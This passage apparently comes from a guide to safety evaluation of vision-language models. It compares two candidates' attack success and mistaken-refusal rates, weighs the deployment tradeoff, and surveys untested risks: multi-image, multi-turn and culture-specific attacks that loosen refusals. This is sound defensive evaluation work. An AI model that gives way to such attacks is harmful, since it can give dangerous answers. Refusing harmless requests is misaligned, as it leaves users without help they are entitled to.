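Candidate B answers 3 percent of the harmful text requests (interval 1.8 to 4.9) and 6 percent of the harmful image-text requests (4.7 to 7.6). It refuses 11 percent of the harmless ones (8.5 to 14.0), and its accuracy is within both limits. B passes narrowly, because one more answered text request would have raised the upper end of the interval for text requests to 5.1 percent.

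With images, d′ is about 2.6 for A and 2.8 for B, a difference small enough to be sampling error. A therefore seems stricter than B rather than better at recognizing harm.

If the customer's users send 50 harmful and 200 alarming but harmless requests with images each month, A would answer about 1 of the harmful requests and refuse 56 of the harmless ones, while B would answer 3 and refuse 22. Choosing A would prevent two harmful answers a month but cause 34 more mistaken refusals. For questions about gears, B is the better choice. If two harmful answers could help someone make a weapon, the provider should have set a much lower ASR limit from the start, and B would have failed it.

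Before release, the provider also checks which requests led to B's 60 image failures. Forty came from the 250 requests in which the picture itself was harmful, an ASR of 16 percent. The original model answered 70 of the same 250, so fine-tuning didn't create this weakness, and restoring the old weights wouldn't remove it. Users of a parts inspector have little reason to upload such pictures. The provider releases B with a filter on uploaded images and adds more harmful pictures to its safety data for the next fine-tuning job.

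### What the benchmarks leave out

FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, XSTest and the VLGuard test set all consist of single English requests with at most one image each, but a customer may send several photographs at once, such as views of a part from different angles. Ding and colleagues' MIS set covers harm that arises from combining two images, but larger groups remain mostly untested. Even when the images were blank, four small ones loosened refusals in MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off about one and a half times as much as one standard image.

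Long conversations are riskier than single requests. *SafeMT* (2025) found that harmful answers became more common as the number of turns rose, and that models were more likely to give harmful answers after describing a sensitive image themselves. In case studies from *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), some models refused an openly unsafe request and then answered a vaguer follow-up. *DailySafe* (2026) notes that earlier multi-turn tests with images mostly measured perception and reasoning, not safety.

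Translating an English safety test isn't enough for other languages, because some risks depend on the local culture. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) covers risks specific to Korean culture and counts a reply as unsafe if either of two judges flags it. Most languages appear to have no such test, so the provider may have to write one with the customer. That test will probably be too small to rule out rare failures. If the model gets through 100 conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.
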